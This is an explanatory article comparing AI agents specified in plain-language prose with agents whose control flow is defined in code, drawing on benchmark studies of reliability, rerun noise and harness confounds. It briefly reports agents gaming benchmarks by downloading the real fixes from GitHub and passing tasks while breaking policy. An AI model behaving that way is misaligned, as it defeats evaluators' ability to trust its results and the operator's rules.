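# Agents specified in plain language and agents defined in code: how they compare on performance and reliability

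## What does it mean to specify an agent in plain language instead of code?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task over several steps and acts on something outside itself, such as a database, a web page, or a customer's account. Its builders can specify its behavior in plain language, as instructions that the model interprets while it works, or in code, as a program that fixes the steps and calls the model only at certain points. Working systems usually combine the two, and builders disagree about how much to specify in each.

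### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a function, y = LM(c), where the context c is everything the model receives on that call and y is the output. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. A prompt is the part of the context that someone wrote to steer the output.

The model needs tools, which are ordinary functions in code, to look up an order or pay out money. A developer describes each tool to the model by its name, purpose and inputs. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the context of the next call to the model. An agent repeats this cycle until some condition ends the run.

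The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: instructions, tools, memory, checks, and the loop that calls the model. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also includes sandboxes (closed-off environments where code can run without doing damage) and limits on permissions. Control flow is the order in which steps run, including branches, loops and stopping. The orchestrator is whatever chooses the next step, which may be a program or the model. The runtime is the software that carries out a specification, whether it is written in plain language or code.

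A natural-language specification is a text in ordinary language that sets out what an agent should do and that a model interprets while the agent runs. In a code-defined agent, a program fixes the order of steps, the branches and the stopping conditions. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024) makes a similar distinction. It uses "agents" only for systems in which the model directs its own process, "workflows" for systems that follow predefined code paths, and "agentic systems" for both. Much of the literature calls both kinds agents.

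### One refund procedure, written three ways

For example, a shop might have a short refund procedure. Customers have 30 days from delivery to ask for a refund, final-sale items are not refundable, and a manager must approve any refund above $200. A customer writes that a lamp delivered three weeks ago buzzes, and asks for a refund. The lamp cost $240.

As a natural-language specification, the procedure could look like this:

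> You handle refund requests for an online shop. Find the order with `look_up_order` before you answer. Refund an order only if it arrived within the last 30 days. Never refund a final-sale item. If the refund is above $200, use `ask_manager` and wait for approval. Then call `issue_refund` and tell the customer the amount.

The harness sends this paragraph to the model together with descriptions of the three tools and the customer's message. The model should first request `look_up_order`. The harness runs the function and appends the result, which shows an ordinary sale of $240 delivered 21 days ago. The next call includes the instructions, the message and the order record, and if the model applies the paragraph correctly, it requests `ask_manager`. After the approval comes back, the model requests `issue_refund`, and a last call produces the reply. The model chooses each step based on the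 paragraph, since no code specifies the sequence. Nothing in the harness so far would stop it from requesting `issue_refund` straight after the lookup.

A graph breaks the same procedure into nodes, each with its own prompt, and edges that determine which node can follow which.

| Node | Prompt in the node | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Find out which order the customer means and look it up. | Order found: Eligibility |
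| Eligibility | Is this item final sale, or did it arrive more than 30 days ago? Answer ELIGIBLE or REFUSE. | ELIGIBLE: Amount. REFUSE: Decline |
| Amount | Is the refund above $200? Answer YES or NO. | YES: Manager. NO: Pay |
| Manager | Summarise the case for the manager in two sentences. | Approval: Pay. Refusal: Decline |
| Pay | Issue the refund and tell the customer the amount. | End |
| Decline | Explain politely why the shop cannot refund this order. | End |

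The lamp case passes through Identify, Eligibility, Amount, Manager and Pay. At Eligibility, the model receives two conditions and the order record, with no mention of managers or $200. It cannot jump straight to Pay because no edge leads there from Eligibility. It can still answer the eligibility question wrongly, in which case the run follows the graph down the wrong branch.

The program version calls a model once, to read the customer's message:

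```python
def handle(message):
    request = model("Does the customer want a refund? "
                    "For which order number?", message)
    if not request.wants_refund:
        return pass_to_staff(message)
    order = look_up_order(request.order_number)
    if order.final_sale or order.days_since_delivery > 30:
        return decline(order)
    if order.amount > 200 and not manager_approves(order):
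        return decline(order)
    issue_refund(order)
    return confirm(order)
```

Here the model only turns free text into two fields. The program compares 21 with 30 and replies from templates. But it handles only the cases its author foresaw. If a customer asks about two orders in one message, the program answers about one of them, because it has a field for only one order number. The prose version might well handle both, even if nobody planned for it.

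### Three choices that usually get lumped together

The three versions differ in three respects, and a developer can decide each one separately. A single scale from loose to strict, roughly like the spectrum Pan and colleagues draw, therefore doesn't capture all the differences. The table adds a fourth version, which keeps the prose paragraph and puts the checks inside the `issue_refund` function.

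| Version | Who picks the next step | What text the model receives | Who checks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | The model | The whole procedure, every time | The model |
| Prose, with checks inside `issue_refund` | The model | The whole procedure, every time | Code, for any payment |
| Graph | Code, acting on the model's answers | The current node's prompt | The model |
| Program | Code | Two short questions and the customer's message | Code |

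Most people who contrast the two designs are thinking of whether the model or the program picks the next step, but some designs fall in between. In *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the program moves between states either by looking for a fixed string in the last output, such as "Error", or by asking a model whether some condition holds. *Agent-Native by Design* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant that always plans, explores the files, edits and verifies in that order. The model gets a choice only after verification, when it can edit again or finish.

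How much text the model receives in each call is a separate question from whether a program or the model chooses the next step. In StateFlow, each call includes only the current state's instructions, along with the shared history of the run. For a database task, Wu and colleagues' longest instruction was 400 tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text), compared with 2,043 for the single prompt of a model-directed agent. But a plain-language specification can also keep prompts short if it is split into files that the model opens when it needs them, and a rigid program can paste the entire refund policy into every call. If an agent defined as a graph outperforms one specified in a paragraph, the reason may be the fixed order of steps or just the shorter text.

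The fourth version in the table shows that moving the rule check from the model to code takes only a small change. The function looks up the order itself and blocks payment for a final-sale item, regardless of how the model came to request it. This is enforcement, meaning that code blocks or corrects a forbidden action instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction not to take it. Anthropic's guide similarly recommends open-ended agents for customer support and adds that code can handle actions such as refunds.

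A check at the moment of payment comes too late to prevent violations of rules about earlier steps, such as confirming a customer's identity before discussing an order. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) is designed around this problem. It turns the policy into a graph but leaves the acting model to pick the steps. A second model follows the graph and sends the acting model a message about the first step still missing. In the version evaluated, code also intercepts the first unauthorised change to an account after each customer message, but an agent that immediately tried again would get through, so the system gives strong advice but falls a little short of enforcing the policy.

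Mixtures like this are normal. Pan and colleagues tried to move as much of the harness as they could into prose, but they still keep tests, parsers, sandboxing and logging in code because those have to work exactly the same way every time. Agents defined in code also contain prose: the nodes of a graph are full of English, and even the refund program includes two questions in plain language. The labels "natural-language" and "code-defined" describe only where the control flow is specified, not what the rest of the system consists of.

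### Where the designs come from

The model-directed loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Earlier work had mostly treated reasoning in text and choosing actions as separate problems. *ReAct* let the model alternate between them by enlarging the agent's set of actions, A, to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An output from L, called a "thought", changes nothing outside the model. It only adds to the context of the next call, where it can help the model keep track of a plan or recover from a dead end. For questions about Wikipedia, the agent could search for a page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer. The prompt contained a handful of examples written by people, and no program determined whether a search or an answer came next. According to Kang and colleagues, customer-service agents still typically pair a loop of this kind with a frontier model.

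StateFlow (March 2024) structures an agent as a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and uses transition rules to determine the next one. Wu and colleagues used six states for their database task: Init, Observe, Solve, Verify, Error and End. Init always runs the same command, which lists the tables. A failed query leads to Error and a successful one to Verify, where the model checks whether the answer is good enough. A cap on the number of transitions keeps the machine from looping forever.

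Other researchers started from standard operating procedures, the step-by-step documents that companies write for their staff. In January 2025 Ye, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SOP-Agent*, had people write such procedures in English that resembles pseudocode, and turned them into a decision graph. Each edge is labeled with either an IF condition or the word ALWAYS. At every step the model receives only the branches leading from its current position and the tools for those branches. Ye and colleagues trace the IF–THEN form to Mycin, an expert system of the 1970s. The model doesn't always follow the graph. In a simulated household, it sometimes picked up the desk lamp when the procedure told it to pick up the object it was supposed to examine. Two months later Kulkarni (2025), in *Agent-S*, automated procedures for online sellers and left each one as a block of text. The model picks the next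 action from that text and a record of what it has done so far. The term "operating-procedure agent" can therefore refer to an agent specified in plain language or to one defined in code.

Graph frameworks turned the state-machine idea into ordinary developer tools. LangGraph is the best documented of them here. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) is a practitioners' guide to it. A developer defines a state object that travels through the run, nodes that each do one step, and conditional edges that read the state and select the next node. A component called a checkpointer saves the state, so a run can stop for days and resume where it left off. In one of the guide's examples, somebody asks whether the company can dismiss an employee at once for expense fraud. The graph drafts an answer, scores the risk as high, pauses for a human reviewer and continues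 once the reviewer responds. The Manager node in the refund graph would work the same way.

Prose specifications also spread through coding assistants. Each product used to read its own instruction file, according to Habr's *AGENTS.md*, with CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code and others for Gemini and Cursor. AGENTS.md is a shared replacement. The project's first commit was on 19 August 2025, according to the *AGENTS.md* page of the Agentic AI Foundation, which now maintains the format. The format's own site, AGENTS.md, reports that more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. The file sits in a project's folder and has no required fields. Typical entries include the command that runs the tests, a rule to use single quotes in code, or an instruction to add tests for any changes. A large project can have many such files. The one nearest to the edited code takes precedence, and an explicit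 request from the user overrides them all.

An AGENTS.md file mostly describes a project, while a SKILL.md file describes how to do one kind of task. The Agent Skills *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with a SKILL.md file, which opens with a name and a description, followed by free-form instructions. At start-up, the agent loads only the name and description, about 100 tokens per skill. It loads the full instructions, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens, when the model selects the skill for a task, and it loads other files only as needed. These files can include scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, which introduced the format, describes a PDF skill with a ready-made program that extracts form fields, since code does this identically each time. Anthropic released the format as an open standard in December 2025. A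 refund skill would probably contain the paragraph above and a few lines of code to count the days since delivery.

Pan and colleagues extend this idea from single tasks to the entire run. Their documents set out stages, roles, retry rules and stopping conditions. These are carried out by a general-purpose runtime, part of which is also a written instruction. Other projects turn the prose into code before the agent starts.

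### Why people prefer one or the other

The simplest argument for specifying agents in prose is that prose is easy to write. Yao and colleagues note that the people who prepared their examples just typed their thoughts next to each action. Ye and colleagues argue that hard-coding a workflow is worth the effort for tasks in heavy demand, such as programming, but not for most company procedures, which keep changing and differ even between companies in the same business. For tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance, Anthropic's guide recommends model-directed agents, provided the operator has some trust in the model's decisions.

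In the refund shop example, changing 30 days to 45 takes one edit in any version. If the shop also wants staff to "be generous when the item arrived damaged", the prose version needs one more sentence. The program needs another model call and another branch, and somebody has to decide what counts as damaged and how generous to be. A graph framework does not remove this work. Dantanarayana and colleagues had to change three separate declarations in the LangGraph version of their coding assistant to give the model one more option.

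People who prefer code start by doubting the model's judgement. Wu and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect a model always to know how far a task has progressed, and they note that its judgements of progress are nearly impossible to track reliably. Anthropic says predefined workflows are predictable and consistent on well-defined tasks, and warns that autonomy brings higher costs and compounding errors. Fu and colleagues favour code because a machine can execute it, people and programs can inspect it, and it preserves the state of the work between steps. Pearson and colleagues care more about governance. When an approval or a retry is a branch in a graph, the run leaves a record of the route it took.

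Advocates of each approach acknowledge its limits. Pan and colleagues list uncertain interpretation, dependence on the particular model, cost and safety among the weaknesses of plain-language agents, and advise keeping permissions and safety checks in code in production. Pearson and colleagues advise against starting with LangGraph, a code framework, when a task has no real branches and no state that must survive a pause.

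## How can the two designs be compared fairly?

Testing these arguments requires a benchmark, which is a set of tasks that both designs attempt and a way of counting successes. The comparisons that follow involve seven benchmarks. Their scores need careful reading because an agent rarely gets the same score twice on the same tasks, and two agents usually differ in more than whether their builders wrote prose or code.

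### The benchmarks and how they score success

SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before the developers addressed it, and has to change the code. It passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests for unrelated functions still do. The agent never sees these tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the set as a human-checked subset of the older SWE-bench.

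Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, so at least about 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, had estimated the error rate at 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

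The audit also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for some problems, which means they had seen those problems in training. Both faults distort comparisons between models more than comparisons between two harnesses on one model, since both harnesses face the same tests and use the same model. But they probably make the difference between harnesses look smaller than it is, because both designs fail tasks whose tests reject correct work, and the harness has little to do when the model remembers the answer.

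Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks for the Linux command line, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task comes with a written instruction, a container to work in, a reference solution and a set of tests, and the score is the share of tasks for which the agent's work passes the tests. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 sampled tasks using the simple agent that ships with the benchmark. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that tasks in benchmarks of this kind often differ from developers' everyday terminal work, so a high score may not carry over to that work.

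OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate real desktop software, and its score is the share of tasks completed. In Pan and colleagues' runs, agents sometimes skipped the graphical interface and finished the task with shell commands or by editing a file. A success on OSWorld therefore doesn't always mean that the agent can use a graphical interface.

*Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses three further benchmarks. GAIA has questions at three levels of difficulty that take several steps of reasoning and tool use, and is scored by the share of correct answers. WorkArena has office tasks on ServiceNow, a web platform that companies use for internal services, and is scored by the share of tasks completed. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates and drew 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same reasoning. It is scored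 by the share of correct answers over all 5,000. In Qi and colleagues' tests, an ordinary model-directed agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 76.4% on GAIA's development questions, 84.9% on the first level of WorkArena and 97.3% on GSM-Symbolic, where another design could therefore add at most 2.7 points.

τ²-bench, from Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, simulates customer service. The agent has a policy document and tools that read and change a company's database, while a second language model plays the customer. There are 115 tasks in retail, 50 for an airline and 114 in telecom. In telecom the customer has tools too, such as the airplane-mode switch on a simulated phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them. Code scores each task once the conversation ends. For retail and airline it mainly compares the database with the one correct result, and for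 telecom it tests conditions such as whether the phone now has service.

This kind of scoring reveals little about how the agent reached the end state. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) point out in *τ-bench*, the predecessor, that an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm. A code-defined agent is supposed to guarantee steps like this confirmation, so a score based on the end state may miss part of what it offers.

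The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Annotators working for Barres and colleagues found customer errors that made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), the maintainers have since corrected more than 75 airline and retail tasks and left telecom unchanged, so older and newer airline scores can't be compared directly. The same is true of scores from different papers, because different models played the customer. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1, *MAD-OPD* used Claude Opus 4.6, and *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation to Southeast Asian languages, used a Qwen model.

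### Average success and Pass^k

Average success is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over the tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues thought this was not enough for customer service, where an agent handles the same kind of request repeatedly. They introduced Pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k attempts. Pass^1 equals average success.

Two agents can both average 60% even if one always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has a 0.6 probability of solving each task on any attempt.

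| Agent | Pass^1 | Pass^2 | Pass^4 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the same 60% of tasks every time | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Solves every task with probability 0.6 | 60% | 36% | 13% | 2% |

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) explains that an agent that solves a task with probability θ succeeds k times in a row with probability θ^k. For the second agent and k = 4, that is 0.6^4, or about 0.13. The two agents have the same average success rate, but running them would be very different. The first agent's operator can find out which requests it fails and send those to staff, whereas the second agent might fail any request on any day. The second agent is better only where somebody can check each result and try again, because at least one of four attempts succeeds on 97% of tasks. That measure is called pass@k, which is sometimes confused with pass^k, the probability that all k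 attempts succeed.

Nobody knows θ in practice, so researchers estimate Pass^k from n attempts at each task. If c attempts succeed, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. With three successes in four attempts and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.5. With k = 4, a single failure makes the estimate zero. Pass^4 from four attempts is therefore a rather coarse estimate, especially on the 50 airline tasks.

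A low Pass^k can come from an agent that fails often or from one that is erratic. *SEATauBench* distinguishes these cases by dividing Pass^k by average success. In the example, with k = 4, the steady agent gets 1 and the erratic one gets 0.22.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Mistral's Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in the researchers' own minimal harness and had a Pass^5 of 49.1%. If every task had had the same 63.5% chance of success, Pass^5 would have been about 10%, so this agent solved most of its tasks dependably. DeepSWE-preview, a smaller model trained for coding, averaged 34.4% in another harness and had a Pass^5 of 15.5%. More than half of its average score came from tasks that it would not reliably solve five times in a row.

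An average can also hold steady while individual results change a lot. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, one agent's overall quality score averaged 67.28 out of 100 across five identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94. But 16 of the 32 scenarios passed the formal checks in some runs and failed in others, while 15 passed every time and one never passed.

### The rerun baseline

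The rerun baseline is how much results change when the same agent is run again with nothing changed. Bjarnason and colleagues measured it for twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature (a setting for how randomly the model picks its next token). The best and worst of ten identical runs on all 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Runs differed even at temperature 0, which should in theory make the model repeat its output. Rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests still change an occasional token. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and every later step built on that difference.

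Many papers run each agent once and report gains of two or three points, but an unchanged agent's score could rise that much by chance. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues implies that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared changes of harness with reruns. They ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, the open-source product OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool and little else. They split SWE-bench Verified into the 45 hardest tasks and 447 others, of which 445 could be scored. All seven models attempted the hard tasks, and four also attempted the larger set. Liu and Han cut off the agents' internet access because, in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the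 real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

No harness led consistently. On the larger set, the 90% interval for the difference between two harnesses on the same model lay within 5 points of zero in eight of twelve comparisons. For Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, the interval for the difference averaged over the four models lay within 2 points of zero. Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed between pass and fail. On the hard tasks, the median was 13% after a rerun, 13% after a change of harness and 26% after a change of model. The agent also edited much the same files after a change of harness as after a rerun.

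There were clear exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. A limit on the length of one response seems to explain at least part of this gap. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a response reaches the limit, but OpenCode does not. 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit helped somewhat, but not by enough to rule out chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, over two runs, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

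A single run can suggest a difference between harnesses that repeated runs don't support. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs together, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

The number of tasks matters as much as the number of runs. Liu and Han calculate that comparing two single runs on 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, the same comparison detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

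*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) avoided the problem of memorised answers by using 80 private tasks, 61 from a company's own code and 19 from recent programming contests. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task in Anthropic's own harness and in deepagents, a harness built on LangGraph that works with models from different companies. GPT-5.5 did the same in OpenAI's harness and in deepagents. On average, the choice of harness made no detectable difference. Anthropic's harness scored 1.25 points below deepagents with Opus, and OpenAI's scored 1.25 points above it with GPT-5.5. However, the 95% interval for Opus ran from 10 points below to 7.5 above, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect.

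For Opus, Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind on the 61 tasks from the company's own code and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 contest problems. These differences nearly cancel out in the average over all 80 tasks. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data and presents it as a pattern for somebody else to test. A permutation test, which shuffles the task labels to see how often chance would produce such a contrast, gave p = 0.003, but with only 19 contest problems the size of the effect is very uncertain. The selection also favoured tasks on which the two companies' agents had disagreed in an earlier round. These made up 24 of the 80 tasks here, compared with 24 of the 256 in the full collection, so the scores aren't representative of ordinary work.

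Both studies compare harnesses built in code, and in all of these harnesses the model chooses its own next step. The studies therefore measure noise and how well a harness suits a model, and do not test prose against code. But they suggest how large a difference must be before it needs an explanation. If a study runs two designs once each on a few dozen tasks and finds them 8 points apart, running the same design twice might well have produced the same gap.

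### What else differs between the two agents

A difference too large to be due to chance can still come from something other than the specification. Five confounds recur in the studies that compare prose with code.

Developers tune a harness to a particular model, and the result may not suit another. Pan and colleagues took their code harness for Terminal-Bench from a project that had optimised it automatically with Claude Opus 4.6, but ran it on gpt-5.4-mini, a smaller model from OpenAI. If the plain-language harness does better in that comparison, the mismatch may be the reason. The effect can be large. Liu and Han cite work in which models trained on runs from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another.

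The two designs may also give the model different text. Barres and colleagues wrote a second version of their telecom policy that spelled out the workflow for each kind of problem. This version slightly raised the scores of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, although the model still chose every step. It lowered the scores when the agent had already received the correct sequence of actions. So if a graph with detailed steps beats a general paragraph, the comparison should also include those steps written as a paragraph.

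The two specifications often run on different underlying agents. Pan and colleagues' prose versions ran on Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own tools and loop, while the code versions kept their original controllers. The adapter that connects a harness to the benchmark can also greatly affect the score. In one study that Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

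The two designs seldom get equal budgets for time, steps and tokens, and results also depend on how runs that exceed the budget are scored. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code was there. With Opus, deepagents reached this limit in 32 of 160 runs and Anthropic's harness in one. Eleven of those 32 runs still passed. If timeouts had counted as failures, as in an early version of the plan, deepagents' pass rate would have dropped from 50% to about 43%, below that of Anthropic's harness. Costs are also easy to get wrong, because some software counts text that the provider has cached as part of the input and some does not. Arjmandi's first version counted this text twice for deepagents and put its cost per solved task with Opus at 2.6 times that of Anthropic's harness. The corrected estimate is 1.3 to 1.6 times.

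Where code cannot check a result, researchers often use a language model to judge it. *SEATauBench* uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether a conversation meets conditions written in plain language. A judge might score a model-directed agent's fluent replies higher than a program's templates, or the reverse, regardless of which one helped the customer. The judge is not necessarily the main source of noise. In *AgentLens*, about 60% of the variation between identical runs came from the formal checks, because the agent sometimes finished a task and sometimes didn't. Consistent bias in the judge is a bigger worry, because repeating the runs would not reveal it.

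## Does an agent get worse when its control logic is rewritten from code into prose?

In the most direct test, Pan and colleagues took three agents whose control flow was in code, rewrote it as prose, and ran both versions on the same benchmarks with the same model. The prose versions did about as well as the code on OSWorld and better on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. But the switch to prose probably explains little of the improvement, because one of the code agents broke down with the model used in the test, and all the prose versions ran on a different underlying agent from the code versions.

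### How an agent runs from a prose document

The system that carries out the documents has four layers.

| Layer | Form | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Base agent | Code | Calls the model in a loop and gives it a terminal |
| Runtime policy | Prose, the same for every harness | Explains how to carry out a harness document |
| Harness document | Prose, different for each harness | Sets out stages, roles, retries and stopping conditions |
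| Scripts and adapters | Code | Run tests, parse results and connect to the benchmark |

The base agent is OpenAI's Codex CLI. Its only outside tool is a terminal, which it can use to edit files, run programs and start further copies of itself. With the runtime policy in its context, it acts as a manager and leaves the task itself to child agents. If the harness document specifies a bug fix and then an independent check, the manager starts one child with a description of the bug, waits for the fix, and starts another child to inspect it. A child can start with the manager's whole conversation or with only the material the manager gives it. Even if the original harness had just one agent, the manager starts a child to do the work, which keeps the control of the run separate from the task.

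Pan and colleagues advise writing these documents in clauses that somebody can check afterwards, such as "write a state file before delegating". They consider "be careful" too weak because it doesn't correspond to any observable behavior.

The experiment tests gpt-5.4-mini in three conditions. In the code condition, the original controller runs the agent. In the prompt condition, Codex CLI receives the harness document as ordinary instructions, without the runtime policy. In the runtime condition, it receives both the document and the policy. The original harnesses are Live-SWE-agent for software problems, an automatically optimised harness for Terminal-Bench, and a SeeAct-style harness that operates a desktop through its graphical interface.

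### The scores and what they cost

Calls, tokens and minutes in this table are averages per task.

| Benchmark | Condition | Score | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Code | 67.0% | 23.3 | 0.28M | 3,500 | 28.9 |
| | Prompt | 77.0% | 36.4 | 2.2M | 27,500 | 5.7 |
| | Runtime | 73.0% | 41.0 | 2.2M | 32,300 | 6.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Code | 36.0% | 223.2 | 10.4M | 17,500 | 19.5 |
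| | Prompt | 57.3% | 41.5 | 3.1M | 51,800 | 11.1 |
| | Runtime | 53.9% | 56.4 | 4.2M | 74,800 | 13.5 |
| OSWorld | Code | 47.1% | 23.3 | 1.4M | 8,900 | 9.0 |
| | Prompt | 47.9% | 35.3 | 1.1M | 12,300 | 4.9 |
| | Runtime | 46.3% | 40.9 | 1.1M | 13,600 | 5.5 |

Neither form is consistently cheaper. On SWE-bench Verified, the prompt version used nearly eight times as many input tokens as the code version because it made more calls and used about 60,000 input tokens per call, compared with 12,000 for the code version. On Terminal-Bench, the code version used more than three times as many input tokens as the prompt version. These totals recount the run's history at every call, so they exaggerate the price difference where a provider charges less for cached text.

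The code versions were slower on all three benchmarks, most of all on SWE-bench Verified, where they took about five times as long. Pan and colleagues suggest that the prose versions were faster because prose lets the model choose the size of its steps more flexibly. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the code version there made fewer calls and wrote far less, yet took about 74 seconds per call, against 9 for the prompt version. Most of the extra time was probably spent outside the model, for example waiting for commands to finish, in which case it is weak evidence that prose itself makes an agent faster.

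### The plain prompt beat the dedicated runtime

The prompt and runtime conditions use the same harness document, model and base agent, and differ only in the runtime policy and the delegation it brings. This makes them the cleanest comparison in the paper. The plain prompt scored higher on all three benchmarks, by 4.0, 3.4 and 1.6 points, and needed fewer calls and less time. Pan and colleagues attribute the runtime's overhead to information lost in handoffs, a fixed amount of added context, and redundant calls by the manager. They treat these as engineering problems in a prototype, and value the runtime partly because it leaves clearer traces of each run.

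All of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Each version attempted the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks once. The prompt version solved 51, including nine that the runtime version failed, and the runtime version solved 48, including six that the prompt version failed. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to six would occur about 60% of the time.

Other work on this kind of task shows that results on three tasks can easily change from one attempt to the next. In *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026), a DeepSeek model attempted the 89 tasks of the slightly newer Terminal-Bench 2.1 four times in each of three harness variants. With each variant, it solved 20 to 23 of the tasks in some attempts and failed them in others.

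For OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, the number of tasks has to be inferred from the percentages. The OSWorld scores fit 121 tasks, with 57 solved by the code, 58 by the prompt and 56 by the runtime. They also fit 361 tasks, which would put the best and worst versions six tasks apart. With either total, the three versions' OSWorld scores don't differ meaningfully.

The main SWE-bench scores are all whole-number percentages, which would fit a sample of 100 tasks. However, the runtime's 73.0% is also the baseline in a later experiment whose smallest difference, 0.2 points, would fit the full 500. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point gap between code and prompt is about 12 points with 100 tasks, so the gap could be chance. With 500 tasks, the margin is between 5 and 6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 4-point gap between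 prompt and runtime is within the margin at either sample size.

The plain prompt's lead on all three benchmarks adds only a little to the evidence, because one condition or the other would lead on all three a quarter of the time even if they were equally good. The results give no reason to think the dedicated runtime improves scores, but they don't establish that it lowers them.

### Why the code version did so badly on Terminal-Bench

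On Terminal-Bench, the code version solved 32 tasks, 19 fewer than the prompt version. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, and it probably arose because the harness had been built for another model.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for better harnesses. A coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, reads the source code, scores and logs of all earlier candidates and writes a new harness as a Python program. The researchers' software scores it, and the cycle repeats. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses. For Terminal-Bench, the search started from two strong existing harnesses, and the best harness it found solved 76.4% of tasks with Opus 4.6. Terminus-KIRA, the better of the two starting harnesses, had solved 74.7%, and Claude Code 58.0%.

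Lee and colleagues searched for a harness and measured its performance on the same 89 tasks. They call this standard practice for a small, heavily contested benchmark, and they checked the winning code for strings copied from particular tasks, but the harness was still fitted to these tasks as well as to Claude. When Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, applied the Meta-Harness method to one set of coding problems and tested the result on another, the score fell from 73.2% to 69.0%. The new harness gained 12.7 points on problems that had previously failed but lost 16.8 on problems that had previously been solved. Pan and colleagues, however, changed the model but used the same tasks as the search, so any fit to the tasks should have favoured the code version.

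The harness's stopping protocol requires two calls from the model, presumably so that the model can't finish by accident. It failed under gpt-5.4-mini, and 66 of the 89 runs continued until they ran out of time.

The averages in the table fit this account, in which the model kept sending short messages without managing to end the run. The code version made 223 model calls per task but only 123 tool calls, so at least 100 model calls per task made no tool call. It produced about 78 tokens per model call, compared with roughly 1,250 for the prompt version.

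A run could time out and still solve its task. Only 23 runs ended in time, but the code version solved 32 tasks, so at least nine of the solved tasks came from runs that timed out. An agent that did the work correctly but failed to stop should have passed the benchmark's tests, unless it later damaged its work. The broken protocol therefore explains the timeouts better than it explains the lost tasks. In many of the failed runs, the work must have been unfinished or wrong, and it isn't clear how much of that a repaired protocol would have prevented.

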